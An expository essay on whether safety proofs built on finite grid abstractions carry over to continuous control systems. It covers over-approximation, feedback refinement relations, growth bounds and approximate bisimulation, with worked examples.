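# Whether safety proofs on discretized models hold in continuous environments

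## Finite models of continuous systems and what a safety proof on them says

Formal verification means proving, usually with a computer's help, that a system meets a requirement in every case, including those nobody has tested. Computer scientists developed it for programs and chips, and since the 1990s control engineers have applied it to machines that run under software control, such as trains, aircraft and robots. Unlike a program, which moves through separate states one step at a time, a moving train passes through infinitely many positions between two points. Engineers often get round this difficulty with a finite model. They divide space into cells and time into steps, prove the controller safe on the model, and then run the controller on a machine that moves continuously. The proof is about the model, and whether it also holds for the machine depends partly on how they built the model.

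### Systems, controllers and safety

The state of a continuous system is a list of real numbers, such as a position and a speed, that can change at every instant. A differential equation ẋ = f(x, u) gives the rate of change, where x is the state and u is the input, a quantity that an operator or a computer can set, such as the force on a brake. A controller is a rule for choosing u from the state or from sensor measurements of it. The rule may allow several inputs. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018), for example, defines a controller as a map from each state to a set of inputs, any of which will do. Control engineers call the controlled system the plant. The plant and controller together form the closed loop, and a safety claim is about the closed loop.

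Most controllers today are digital, so the closed loop is usually a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion, given by differential equations, with discrete jumps between modes. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) uses a thermostat as the example. The temperature x falls at the rate 0.1x when the heater is off and changes at the rate 5 − 0.1x when it is on. The heater may come on once the temperature is below 19 degrees and must come on by 18. The model therefore describes every thermostat that turns the heater on somewhere in that range, and a proof about the model covers them all.

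A safety property requires that the system never enter a given set of unsafe states. *An introduction to model checking* (2008) gives the usual slogan, "nothing bad ever happens", and contrasts safety with liveness, which requires that something good happen eventually. One bad run disproves a safety property, while good runs, however many, leave the question open. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that a bad run has an identifiable moment at which the bad thing happens, so a finite piece of the run is enough to disprove the property.

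Another of Henzinger's examples illustrates what proving such a property involves. A train signals its approach 1,000 metres before a level crossing and travels at no more than 50 metres per second. The gate must be shut whenever the train is within 10 metres, and it takes ten seconds to close because it swings through 90 degrees at 9 degrees per second. The fastest train reaches the 10-metre mark in 19.8 seconds, so the gate's controller has at most 9.8 seconds to react. Slower trains arrive later, so they don't need to be simulated.

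### Why provers want finite models

In most systems the worst case is hard to spot by eye, but if a model has finitely many states, a computer can check all of them. *Introduction* (Katoen, 2007), the first lecture of a university course, defines this method, model checking, as a systematic check of a formal property on a finite-state model. Its example has three processes that share a number x. Inc adds 1 if x is below 200, Dec subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and Reset sets x to 0 if it equals 200. Each process seems to keep x between 0 and 200. The model checker SPIN nevertheless found a run of about 1,800 steps that ends with x at −1, an error that a tester would find only by luck. In that run, Dec checks that x is above 0 when x is 200, Reset sets x to 0, and then Dec subtracts 1.

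Kang and Kim note that checking every state counts as a proof because the list of states is complete. But n bits of memory allow 2ⁿ states, so the list soon becomes unmanageable, and provers look instead for an invariant, a property that holds in every initial state, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Each condition concerns only a single state or step, but together they establish safety for runs of any length.

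Model checkers generally need a finite or countable set of states, with exceptions for a few special classes of system (Abate, 2025, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*), but the states of a continuous system cannot be listed one by one. *Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 2000) identified classes of hybrid system that reduce to finite, purely discrete systems while preserving every property that temporal logic, the standard language for requirements over time, can express. But no algorithm can decide, for every hybrid system, whether it ever reaches a given state. Outside these classes, the finite model generally differs from the original system, and anyone applying a safety proof from one to the other has to account for the difference.

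Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) describe the usual procedure in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*. Engineers start with the concrete system, which is the continuous system as its equations describe it. They replace it with an abstraction, a finite model in which each state stands for a region, or cell, of the concrete system's states. They solve the control problem on the abstraction with an algorithm for finite systems, then use the resulting controller on the concrete system. They put a quantizer between the sensor and the controller to turn each measurement into a cell number. Two quantities describe how fine the abstraction is. The grid radius η is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and the sampling period τ is the time between the controller's successive readings or decisions. A finer abstraction takes more computation,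 and Reissig and colleagues warn that an abstraction may well have millions of states and billions of transitions.

### From the finite model to the machine

A safety proof on a finite model must carry over to the continuous equations, then to the running code, and then to the physical world before it shows that a machine is safe. The result carries over at each step only if someone shows that the two agree in the respects that matter.

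Code replaces the real numbers in the equations with machine words of fixed length. Katoen recalls the Ariane 5 rocket, which crashed 36 seconds after its launch in June 1996 because its software converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit integer. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) isolates faults of this sort in programs for small industrial controllers by running two checks that use the same property and input bounds and differ only in word width. If the program is safe in the abstract model but unsafe at the width of the actual device, the fault comes from the width alone.

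The relation between the code and the world poses a different kind of problem, because the world is not a mathematical object. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asked whether a correctness proof would have helped the American missile-warning system that mistook the rising moon for an attack in 1960, and whether we would feel safer if all such systems were provably correct. Smith's answer was no. Ladkin, who calls this conclusion drastic, explains that mathematical verification does not address the relation between the model and the real world. The warning system could have been proved correct against a specification that omitted the moon.

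In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that verifying programs is impossible in principle, because a program in the memory of a physical computer is not the abstract object that the theorem is about. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this objection applies only to someone who would give up testing altogether. Physicists also prove theorems about mathematical models of the world and then check the predictions. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a proof for all its functions, but its developers still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's timing, and whether the interface is what they intended.

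Paulson's reply seems right, but it puts the burden on whoever checks the model. Kang and Kim list what a safety proof depends on but does not establish: a checker that accepts only valid proofs, a consistent mathematical theory, definitions that capture what people mean by safety, and a model that matches the deployed system. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) state this as a rule of inference. An abstract guarantee, proved of a model, becomes an operational guarantee about a real system in its environment if the assumptions connecting the two are true. They collected 423 such assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Of the labels they attached to these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, although a controller that misreads its surroundings can do harm even when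 the model is perfect. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems, reports that few approaches provide evidence for every step from the specification to the compiled program on real hardware.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a robot that drives along a corridor towards an obstacle at distance d. The robot's controller runs at least once every ε seconds and may choose any speed up to V if d ≥ εV; otherwise it stops the robot. The robot covers at most εV before the next decision, so d never falls below zero. Bohrer and colleagues prove this for the differential equation that describes the robot's motion. They carry the result down to machine code, using a verified compiler and arithmetic that keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number. They do not prove that the physical system follows the equation.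 Monitors check successive sensor readings against it while the robot drives, for instance to see whether the robot has moved faster than V, and the guarantee holds as long as the readings comply. The team also lists what it assumes without proof, including the correctness of some 12,000 lines of code at the core of two theorem provers.

So the theorem covers the equations and the code, and it covers the world as long as the monitored condition holds. It does not involve a finite model. A theorem covers only the links in its statement, so anyone who proves a controller safe on a grid still has to show that the result carries over to the equations.

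### A false proof

That first passage can fail even when the code is perfect and the equations are exactly true. Take a system whose state is a single number:

x⁺ = 3x + u

Here x⁺ is the state one step later. With no input, the state triples at every step. The safe band is |x| ≤ 0.25. The finite model divides the line into cells 0.2 wide, with centres at multiples of 0.2, so η = 0.1. The controller receives only the centre c of the current cell and applies u = −3c, which would bring the state to 0 in one step if the state were exactly at the centre.

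The obvious finite model lets each centre stand for its whole cell. From c the next state is 3c − 3c = 0. Three centres, −0.2, 0 and 0.2, lie inside the safe band, and all three go to 0 and stay there. A model checker can confirm this in three look-ups. The algebra is right and the search is complete, so the check proves that x stays at 0 after the first step in the model, but this doesn't hold for the real system. If the real state is 0.09, its cell has centre 0, so the controller applies no input and the state goes to 0.27, outside the band.

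To see what went wrong, write the real state as x = c + e, where e is its offset from the centre and |e| ≤ 0.1. Then

x⁺ = 3(c + e) − 3c = 3e

The controller cancels the cell's centre but not the state's offset from it, which the system triples. Any offset larger than 0.25/3, about 0.083, takes the state out of the band in one step, and a sixth of every cell has an offset that large. Smaller offsets can take it out over several steps, as when 0.01 grows to 0.03, then 0.09, then 0.27. Testing might miss the fault because some runs never leave the band. A run that starts at 0.05, for example, moves to 0.15 and then alternates between −0.15 and 0.15 forever.

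A proof method is sound if every controller it proves safe on the finite model is also safe on the concrete system. Proving safety on the centre-to-centre model is unsound for this system.

A method has the opposite failing, conservatism, when it cannot prove that a safe system is safe. If the band were |x| ≤ 0.3, the same controller would be safe, since 3e never exceeds 0.3. But a method that allowed for offsets of 0.12 instead of 0.1 would have to allow for 3e = 0.36 and would find no proof. In his tutorial on model checking, Merz describes the symptom as a counterexample in the model that matches no run of the actual system. Conservatism makes engineers accept lower performance or use more computing time, but unsoundness is worse because the output shows no sign of it.

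Some proofs use a certificate instead of a finite model. A certificate is a function of the state that proves safety if it satisfies certain inequalities everywhere they are required to hold. Checking those inequalities only at grid points can miss violations elsewhere. For example, suppose the function is |x|, and the requirement is that whenever it is at most 0.25, it is still at most 0.25 one step later. This requirement holds at the three centres but fails at x = 0.09.

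A safety proof on a finite model counts only if the model is mathematically related to the concrete system, which is why Abate insists that an abstraction "isn't just a mere approximation". The centre-to-centre model lacks this relation, and finer cells alone do not supply it. They shrink the offset, but the model gives the same result for every cell width, so it cannot be used to distinguish a safe grid from an unsafe one. Reissig and colleagues establish the relation by including in the model every move that any state in a cell could make. Another option is to keep the rounding and prove a bound on the distance between the two systems. *Symbolic Control of Incrementally Stable Systems* (Girard, 2013) does this for systems whose trajectories draw together under the same inputs, so that old rounding errors fade as new ones arrive. Girard's theorem does not apply to the example, because the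 factor 3 drives neighbouring states apart.

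## Grids that cover every possible move of the real system

The usual fix for the centre-to-centre model is an over-approximation, a model that contains every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. If no run of this larger model reaches an unsafe state, no run of the real system does either, so the method is sound. It can be conservative, though, because the extra behaviour may reach an unsafe state even when the real system cannot.

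### Building the model and solving it

Reissig and colleagues first cover the state space with box-shaped cells and choose a finite list of inputs. Bounded cells fill the region of interest, and a few unbounded "overflow" cells cover everything outside it. The model has no moves out of an overflow cell, so a controller fails if it lets the state enter one.

For each combination of cell and input, a computer then solves the differential equation from the cell's centre over one sampling period τ, holding the input constant. A formula called a growth bound limits how far from the resulting end point the other states in the cell can end up. A box of that size around the end point encloses everything the system can reach from the cell. The computer adds a transition to every cell that the box touches, so a cell usually has several successors under each input.

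The grid must also represent the safe set conservatively. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) counts a cell as safe only if all of it lies inside the safe set.

What remains is a problem about a finite graph, which Meyer, Rungger and colleagues (2017), in *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers*, treat as a game for two players. The controller picks an input, and an opponent picks which of the possible successors comes next. The opponent stands for everything the model leaves open, such as the state's exact position within its cell and any disturbance. To solve the game, the algorithm starts with the set W of all safe cells and applies one rule:

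Remove a cell from W if it has no input whose successors all lie in W.

Removing one cell can leave its neighbours without a good input, so the algorithm repeats the rule until it removes no more cells. It always stops because there are finitely many cells. In each remaining cell, the controller permits every input that keeps all successors in W.

Often several inputs remain, and engineers can choose among them for other reasons, such as saving energy, without affecting safety. Meyer and colleagues compared ways of choosing in simulations of a building's climate control and of a pole balanced on a cart, and found that long-run costs differed by a factor of up to 50.

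The finished controller is a table of inputs indexed by cell number. At each sampling instant, the quantizer supplies the current cell number, and the controller applies the corresponding input until the next sample.

### Why safety carries over

The proof is by induction over the sampling instants. Suppose the system starts in a cell of W. That cell lies inside the safe set, so the starting state is safe.

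Suppose that at some later instant the state x lies in a cell of W, and the controller applies an input u that it permits there. One period later, the new state x′ lies inside the enclosure that the computer calculated for that cell and input, so every cell containing x′ is a successor in the model. The controller permits u only if all successors of that cell under u belong to W, so x′ also lies in a cell of W and is safe. The same argument applies to the next step.

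W is an invariant in the sense of the previous section. The argument holds even with coarse cells and loose enclosures, although these make W more likely to be empty. The induction covers only the sampling instants, so the motion between them needs a separate argument.

### Simulation, alternating simulation and feedback refinement

The induction relies on a match between the cells and the real states. The oldest kind is a simulation relation, which pairs concrete states with abstract ones. Whenever a concrete state x moves to x′, any abstract state paired with x must be able to move to some abstract state paired with x′. This condition is enough to check a closed loop in which the inputs are already fixed.

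Designing a controller requires more, because the controller must choose the inputs. An alternating simulation relation therefore requires that, for every pair (x, x̂) and every input û that the model allows in x̂, the concrete system has an input u such that every state u can lead to from x is paired with some state û can lead to from x̂. The inputs u and û may differ, and u may depend on the exact value of x.

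That freedom causes two difficulties, which Reissig and colleagues illustrate with very small systems. One has three states, two of which share an abstract state. In one of these two, input 1 leads to the third state and input 0 leaves the system where it is, while in the other the inputs have the opposite effects. An alternating simulation exists because each of the two has an input that leads to the third state. But a controller that receives only the abstract state must use the same input in both, and in one of them the system then stays where it is, a transition that the model does not contain. To avoid this, the controller needs the exact state, which a real sensor rarely supplies.

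The other difficulty is the size of the controller. Cells may overlap, so one concrete state can belong to several, and alternating simulation requires only that the model has a transition to at least one of them. To keep track of which one, the controller has to contain the whole finite model and run it alongside the real system.

A feedback refinement relation removes both difficulties by demanding more. Let Q pair each concrete state with the abstract states that stand for it, which on a grid are the cells that contain it. For every pair (x, x̂):

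1. Every input that the model allows in x̂ must also be available to the concrete system in x.
2. For every such input u, Q(F(x, u)) ⊆ F̂(x̂, u).

Here F(x, u) is the set of states that the concrete system can reach from x in one step, and F̂(x̂, u) is the set of successors of x̂ in the model. The concrete system uses the same input as the model, so the controller doesn't need the state's exact position in the cell. Every cell that contains the new state must be a successor, so it doesn't matter which of them the quantizer outputs. The grid construction meets both conditions. *CSymPlan* (2026), a method for robot arms with many joints, uses the same two conditions to connect its finite model to the arm.

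Reissig and colleagues prove that if Q is a feedback refinement relation, then any controller that works with the finite model also works with the real system through the quantizer, and every run of the real closed loop has a counterpart in the model's closed loop. This holds for every requirement on the sequence of sampled states and inputs, and safety is the simplest such requirement.

They also prove the converse, that if every controller carries over in this way, then Q must be a feedback refinement relation. If the model lacks a move that the real system can make from some cell under some input, then a controller that applies this input in this cell does not carry over, because the real closed loop can make a move that has no counterpart in the model. Since the converse concerns all controllers at once, a particular controller may still be safe on the real system when the relation fails,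 for example if it never uses that input, but its safety then needs a separate proof.

Reissig and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, any control problem that can be solved using some feedback refinement relation can also be solved using a model whose abstract states are cells covering the state space.

Overlapping cells are useful when sensors are inexact. Near a border, a small error can put the measurement in the neighbouring cell, so a method that assigns exactly one cell to each state cannot allow for any error. Enlarging each cell by the size of the error solves this. Adding the error to the model's transitions does not, as a counterexample from Reissig and colleagues shows. In their example, a system must reach a goal from one of two states that its sensor can confuse, and each state needs a different input. If the error is part of the transitions, the state itself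 can jump between the two in the model, but the controller always reads it correctly, so the proof succeeds. The real system can stay in one state while the sensor reports the other, and receive the wrong input forever.

### The growth bound

The quality of the model depends on how tightly the computer can enclose the states reachable from a cell. Take one dimension first. Let L be an upper bound on the slope of f with respect to the state, and let w be the largest disturbance to the rate of change. Compare the undisturbed trajectory from the cell's centre with a disturbed trajectory from anywhere else in the cell, and call the distance between them ρ. The equation drives the two apart at a rate of at most Lρ, and the disturbance adds at most w, so ρ grows no faster than Lρ + w. At the start ρ is at most η. After time τ it is therefore at most

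e^(Lτ)η + (w/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1)

The first part is the cell's original radius, stretched by the dynamics, and the rest is the accumulated disturbance. If L is zero, the bound is η + wτ.

L is like a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast a function's output can change as its input changes, except that L can be negative. Henzinger's thermostat with the heater off follows ẋ = −0.1x, so L = −0.1. Without disturbance, a cell with a radius of 0.5 degrees shrinks to about 0.45 in one unit of time. A disturbance of up to 0.05 exactly offsets this shrinkage, so the radius stays at 0.5. If L were +0.1, the same cell and disturbance would give a radius of about 0.61.

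With several state variables, Reissig and colleagues replace the single radius by a list r of half-widths, one for each variable, and L by a matrix. The new half-widths are

r′ = e^(L(u)τ) r + ∫₀^τ e^(L(u)s) w ds

The entry of L in row i and column j bounds how strongly an error in variable j affects the rate of change of variable i. Diagonal entries keep their sign because a variable can damp its own error. The other entries are absolute values because the errors in two different variables may have any combination of signs. The bounds need to hold only in the region that the trajectories can visit, and a computer can find them with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The safety argument also works with any other method that encloses the reachable states.

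The matrix L(u) depends on the input, and accounting for this can decide whether a proof succeeds. One test problem from Reissig and colleagues is a vehicle with two position coordinates and a heading. Its cells have half-widths of 0.1 in position and π/35, about 0.09 radians, in heading, and τ is 0.3. Only heading errors spread, adding to the position error at a rate that depends on speed and steering. The position half-width grows from 0.1 to about 0.129 at the highest speed and sharpest steering, but only to about 0.108 at the lowest forward speed, going straight. When the team used the worst case for every input, the number of transitions rose by about 16%, from 37,266,181 to 43,288,873, and the extra transitions left the finite problem without a solution.

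### The example repaired

The system in the false proof was x⁺ = 3x + u, with a safe band of |x| ≤ 0.25. One step triples every distance, so a cell of radius η has an image of radius 3η, and the input only shifts that image.

At η = 0.1, three cell centres lie inside the band, but only the middle cell, from −0.1 to 0.1, lies completely inside it. W therefore starts with a single cell. That cell's image is 0.6 wide, so no input can fit it inside the band, which is 0.5 wide. The algorithm removes the cell on its first pass, leaving W empty. No proof is possible on this grid, and moving the cells along the line would not help. The same is true for any radius above 0.25/3, about 0.083.

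At η = 0.05 the cells are 0.1 wide, and five of them, centred at −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, fill the band exactly. The controller again applies u = −3c, where c is the centre of the current cell. The image of each of the five cells is the interval [−0.15, 0.15], which touches only the five cells in the band, the outer two at a single point each. The algorithm removes none of them, and the controller is safe for every starting state in the band.

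Checking the controller now involves 25 transitions instead of three, but the result differs between a grid that works and one that doesn't, which it did not with the centre-to-centre model.

The images stop 0.1 short of the edge of the band, so the controller also tolerates any disturbance smaller than 0.1 per step. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (2026) develops a general method for finding such margins. The method takes a controller built on a finite model without disturbances and uses a model of the disturbed system to determine how much disturbance the controller can withstand. The resulting margins are less conservative than those from an earlier method.

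### What the grid costs

The method works especially well on the vehicle problem, in which a vehicle must keep returning to two regions of a maze forever while avoiding the walls. The grid has 51 × 51 × 35 cells, about 91,000, and there are 49 inputs, with an average of about eight transitions for each combination of cell and input. Reissig and colleagues built the model in 2.25 seconds and solved it in 0.54. They report that an earlier method, on an older processor, took 13,509 and 535 seconds for the same steps on a similar problem with a much simpler requirement.

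Their other example is the landing of a DC-9 airliner, with speed, flight-path angle and altitude as the state. The thrust may differ from the commanded value by up to 5,000 newtons and the angle of attack by up to a quarter of a degree, and the altitude reading may be off by up to 5 centimetres. The team divided each variable into 210 intervals, which makes about 9.3 million cells. Even with only 20 inputs, the model had about 9.38 billion transitions, and it took 674 seconds to build and 26 seconds to solve.

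Both systems have three state variables. Adding a fourth at the resolution of the landing example would raise the number of cells to 1.9 billion. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. Reissig and colleagues expect every grid-based method to share this problem.

Changing the shape of the cells cannot eliminate the exponential growth in their number with the state dimension n. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, treat a finite model as lossy compression, in which a cell's index is a short code for a trajectory. For deterministic systems without inputs, they prove that the average squared error of a model with N cells is at least a constant times N^(−2/n), where the constant depends on how complicated the trajectories are. Along this bound, halving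 the root-mean-square error takes 2ⁿ times as many cells.

That result concerns accuracy averaged over the state space, but a safety proof needs accuracy mainly where the state comes close to danger. Multi-scale methods exploit this. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* uses several layers of grid, doubling the cell width and the sampling period with each layer, and uses fine cells only where the coarse ones fail. An earlier layered algorithm used coarse cells only if they formed an invariant by themselves, whereas Hsu and colleagues count a coarse cell as safe if finer cells inside it are safe. They also compute transitions only when the algorithm needs them. In their example of a state circling among obstacles, coarse cells covered almost everything except the areas around the obstacles and the edge of the safe region. The algorithm ran twice as fast as its predecessor, a useful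 gain but a small one next to a factor of 2ⁿ. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) also varies the resolution, for models that stay within a fixed distance of the real system.

Splitting the system into parts reduces the computation much more. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (Meyer, Girard and Witrant, 2017) does this for the temperatures in a ring of rooms, each with its own heater. It builds a small finite model for each room that includes the temperatures of the two neighbouring rooms but has only the room's own heater as a control, and it assumes that the neighbours stay within their limits. *Barrier Function-based Distributed Symbolic Controller for Multi-Agent Systems* (Sundarsingh, Das and colleagues, 2023) designs a controller for each robot separately,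 then rules out collisions with a barrier function that limits how quickly two robots may approach each other.

| Problem | One grid for everything | Built from parts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rooms, 20 intervals each | 18,339 s | 3.84 s |
| 20 rooms, 10 intervals each | out of reach | 3.04 s |
| 2 robots | 170 s | 32 s |
| 3 robots | unfinished after 4 weeks | 85,985 s |

The method works so well for the rooms because heat passes only between neighbours, so no model needs more than three variables. A single grid for 20 rooms would have 10²⁰ cells. But any two robots can collide, so the method has to recombine their models before it can rule out a collision. It takes about a day even for three robots that move in whole steps on a floor of 10 by 10 units.

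Another approach is to build the finite model of a simpler system than the real one. *Scalable and Approximation-free Symbolic Control for Unknown Euler-Lagrange Systems* (2025) does this for mechanical systems whose equations are unknown. Its grid represents only a single integrator, a system whose input is its velocity, so the reachable sets are easy to compute. The controller on the grid must then satisfy a modified version of the original requirement.

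### What a failed proof shows

If W ends up empty, the opponent can force a violation from every cell of the finite model, but this doesn't prove that the concrete system is unsafe. Hsu and colleagues state that the algorithm is sound but not complete, so a controller may exist for a state that the algorithm has discarded, and a finer grid may reveal it.

In the example, the enclosures at η = 0.1 are exact, so the failure shows that no controller reading only those cell numbers can keep every state of a cell inside the band. But a controller that knows the exact state can apply u = −3x and bring the system to 0 in one step, and at η = 0.05 even the cell numbers are enough. The vehicle's failure established less, because the grid and inputs were adequate and only the growth bound was too loose.

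Splitting a system into smaller models can also prevent designers from finding a controller. In the four-room building, with each temperature range divided into only five intervals, a single grid for all four rooms gave a controller that covered 525 of the 625 cells, while the overlapping models gave none. With ten intervals, the overlapping models covered 8,710 of 10,000 cells, compared with 8,900 for the single grid. Models that left out the neighbouring rooms produced no controller at any resolution the designers tried.

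An engineer whose proof fails therefore has several things to try before concluding that the system itself is at fault. Using smaller cells is the obvious remedy, but it takes the most computation. Reissig and colleagues point out that one can also tighten the enclosures without changing the grid, by splitting a cell into smaller boxes, enclosing what each can reach, and combining the results. Adding inputs gives the controller more moves. Changing the sampling period helps in some cases, but a shorter one isn't always better. If the state barely moves in one period, the enclosure still touches the neighbouring cells, so the opponent can push the state a whole cell per period in a direction in which the real system hardly drifts.

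None of these remedies can show that a safe controller does not exist. That would require a model in which the opponent can make only moves that the real system can make, but an over-approximation contains extra moves by design.

A successful proof covers only starting states in W, which may be smaller than the safe set. With 20 intervals per room, the single grid for the four-room building gave a controller for 145,180 of its 160,000 cells. The proof gives no guarantee for the other 14,820, although they are all inside the safe temperature range.

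## Finite models that track the real system within a fixed distance

To prove that no safe controller exists, engineers need a finite model in which every move has a counterpart in the real system, and vice versa. This two-way match can be exact only for special classes of system, but for many others it can hold to within a fixed distance ε, called the precision.

### Exact bisimulation

A bisimulation is a simulation relation that works in both directions. In *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, Girard and Pappas (2007) define it for systems whose states have outputs, such as a position or the name of a region. The relation pairs states that have the same output. Whenever either system moves from a paired state, the other can move under the same input so that the new states are also paired. If every starting state of each system is paired with a starting state of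 the other, both systems can reach exactly the same outputs. A safety proof or counterexample for the finite system is then also valid for the continuous one.

Some continuous systems have a finite model of this kind. *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Pola and Tabuada, 2007) traces the search for such models to the 1990s, when Alur and Dill found one for timed automata. A timed automaton is a program with clocks that all run at rate 1. The program can reset the clocks to zero and compare them with whole numbers. Two sets of clock readings are interchangeable if they lie between the same whole numbers and the clocks will reach their next whole numbers in the same order. The model does not need to distinguish between readings above the largest number in the program, so there are finitely many classes of interchangeable readings.

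In a rectangular automaton, each variable may change at any rate within a given range. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) use the example of a water tank whose level falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises at 1 to 3, depending on a valve. They give an algorithm that decides which states such an automaton can reach, provided that it never compares variables with different ranges and resets a variable whenever that variable's range changes. A real tank breaks the reset condition, since the water level doesn't jump when the valve turns. The algorithm translates an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks.

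That translation preserves reachability, but it is not always a bisimulation. *Computing simulations on finite and infinite graphs* shows that rectangular automata with two variables can have infinitely many classes of bisimilar states. Grouping states that simulate each other instead produces finitely many classes, and the resulting model still preserves safety.

Lafferriere, Pappas and Sastry (2000), in *O-Minimal Hybrid Systems*, allow more complex motion and prove that their systems always have a finite bisimilar model. The sets and trajectories must be definable in an o-minimal theory, a mathematical language in which every definable subset of the line consists of finitely many points and intervals. This rules out a trajectory that crosses the same border infinitely often. In exchange for the more complex motion, each jump must reset the continuous state. Alur and colleagues note that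 an exact finite model generally requires tight restrictions on either the continuous motion or the jumps.

The problem becomes unsolvable slightly outside these classes. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide reachability for all timed automata with a single stopwatch, a clock that the program can pause. Their proof uses two-counter machines, which have two whole-number variables and can only add 1 to them, subtract 1 or test for zero. These machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether one halts. A real-valued variable can store a counter n of any size, for example as 2⁻ⁿ, which lets a hybrid automaton imitate the machine and enter a marked state when it halts. An algorithm that decided reachability would therefore also decide whether the machine halts. No algorithm can turn every hybrid system into an exact finite model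 either, because searching that model would decide reachability.

### Matching up to a distance

Exact matching is also too strict for most physical systems. If the output is the position itself, a moving system has infinitely many outputs and a finite model has only finitely many. Girard and Pappas therefore relax the definition. An approximate bisimulation with precision ε is a relation in which every pair (x, q) of a real state and a model state meets three conditions:

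1. The outputs of x and q are at most ε apart.
2. For every move of the real system from x to some x′, the model has a move from q, under the same input, to some q′ that is paired with x′.
3. For every move of the model from q to some q′, the real system has a move from x, under the same input, to some x′ that is paired with q′.

Each step from one pair of related states leads to another, so the outputs stay within ε of each other however long the systems run. A bound on single-step error would be much weaker, because such errors can accumulate. Setting ε to zero gives exact bisimulation.

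To transfer a safety proof, the engineer shrinks the safe set to the points that are more than ε from every unsafe point. If the model stays inside the shrunken set, the real system stays inside the original one.

Girard (2010), in *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation*, gives such a controller. In a real state x, it permits every input that the model's controller permits in any model state paired with x. Suppose it applies an input permitted in one such model state, q. Since q lies in the shrunken set and x is within ε of q, x is safe. After the step, the new real state is paired with a successor q′ of q. The model's controller keeps every successor in the shrunken set and permits at least one input there, so the same argument applies to the next step.

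Girard also proves two results in the other direction, for controllers with the same inputs and sampling period:

- If some controller can keep the real system inside the safe set shrunk by 2ε, Girard's method finds one that permits at least the same inputs from the same states.
- If no controller can keep the model inside the safe set expanded by ε, no controller can keep the real system inside the safe set itself.

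The first result limits how conservative the method can be. The second makes it possible to prove that a task is impossible.

### Why the system has to forget its errors

*Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (Girard, Pola and Tabuada, 2008) shows how to build such a model for a switched system, in which the controller chooses among finitely many modes, each with its own differential equation. The model's states are grid points. From each point, a computer simulates each mode for one sampling period τ and rounds the result to a grid point within η. This is essentially the centre-to-centre model behind the false proof for x⁺ = 3x + u. It is sound here because the safe set is smaller and the system must be incrementally stable, meaning that any two trajectories under the same inputs draw together over time. Unlike ordinary stability, this does not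 require trajectories to converge to a resting point.

The simplest example is ẋ = −x + u. Under the same input, the distance between two trajectories shrinks by a factor of e^(−τ) in one sampling period. Rounding then adds at most η. If the real state and the model state were at most ε apart before the step, they are at most e^(−τ)ε + η apart after it. This is no more than ε if

η ≤ (1 − e^(−τ))ε

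Suppose ε = 0.05. With τ = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 9.5% per period, and η can be at most about 0.0048. With τ = 1, the distance shrinks by 63% per period, and η can be as large as about 0.032. Faster sampling needs a finer grid because the model rounds more often and each error has less time to fade before the next. For short periods, the limit on η is close to τε, so halving τ roughly doubles the number of grid points along each axis.

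With the sign reversed, the system is ẋ = x + u, and distances grow by a factor of e^0.1, about 1.105, in each period of 0.1. If every step adds a rounding error of 0.0048 in the same direction, the total after 100 steps is

0.0048 × (e^10 − 1)/(e^0.1 − 1) ≈ 1,000

A finer grid only delays this growth. If the real system and the finite model merely receive the same inputs, no grid radius above zero keeps them within a fixed distance forever.

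The stable example also illustrates how to prove that safe control is impossible. Suppose that ẋ = −x + u has only the inputs 2 and 3, and the safe band is |x| ≤ 1. The inputs drive the state towards 2 and 3 respectively, both outside the band. With ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the model leaves even the wider band |x| ≤ 1.05 under every sequence of inputs. By Girard's second result, no controller that chooses between these inputs every 0.1 time units can keep the real system in the safe band.

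### The general condition

With several state variables, two trajectories may move apart for a while before they converge, so the ordinary distance is not always a suitable measure. Girard and colleagues use a Lyapunov function V(x, y) instead, which measures how far apart two states are and decreases steadily when both follow the same mode. It has to meet three requirements:

- α₁(‖x − y‖) ≤ V(x, y) ≤ α₂(‖x − y‖), which ties V to the ordinary distance ‖x − y‖.
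- V decreases at a rate of at least κV along any two trajectories in the same mode, so it shrinks by at least a factor of e^(−κτ) per sampling period.
- |V(x, y) − V(x, z)| ≤ γ(‖y − z‖), which limits how much V can change when one of the states moves.

Here α₁, α₂ and γ are increasing functions that start from zero. The theorem states that if one such V works for all modes and

η ≤ min{ γ⁻¹((1 − e^(−κτ)) α₁(ε)), α₂⁻¹(α₁(ε)) }

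then the sampled system and the grid model are approximately bisimilar with precision ε.

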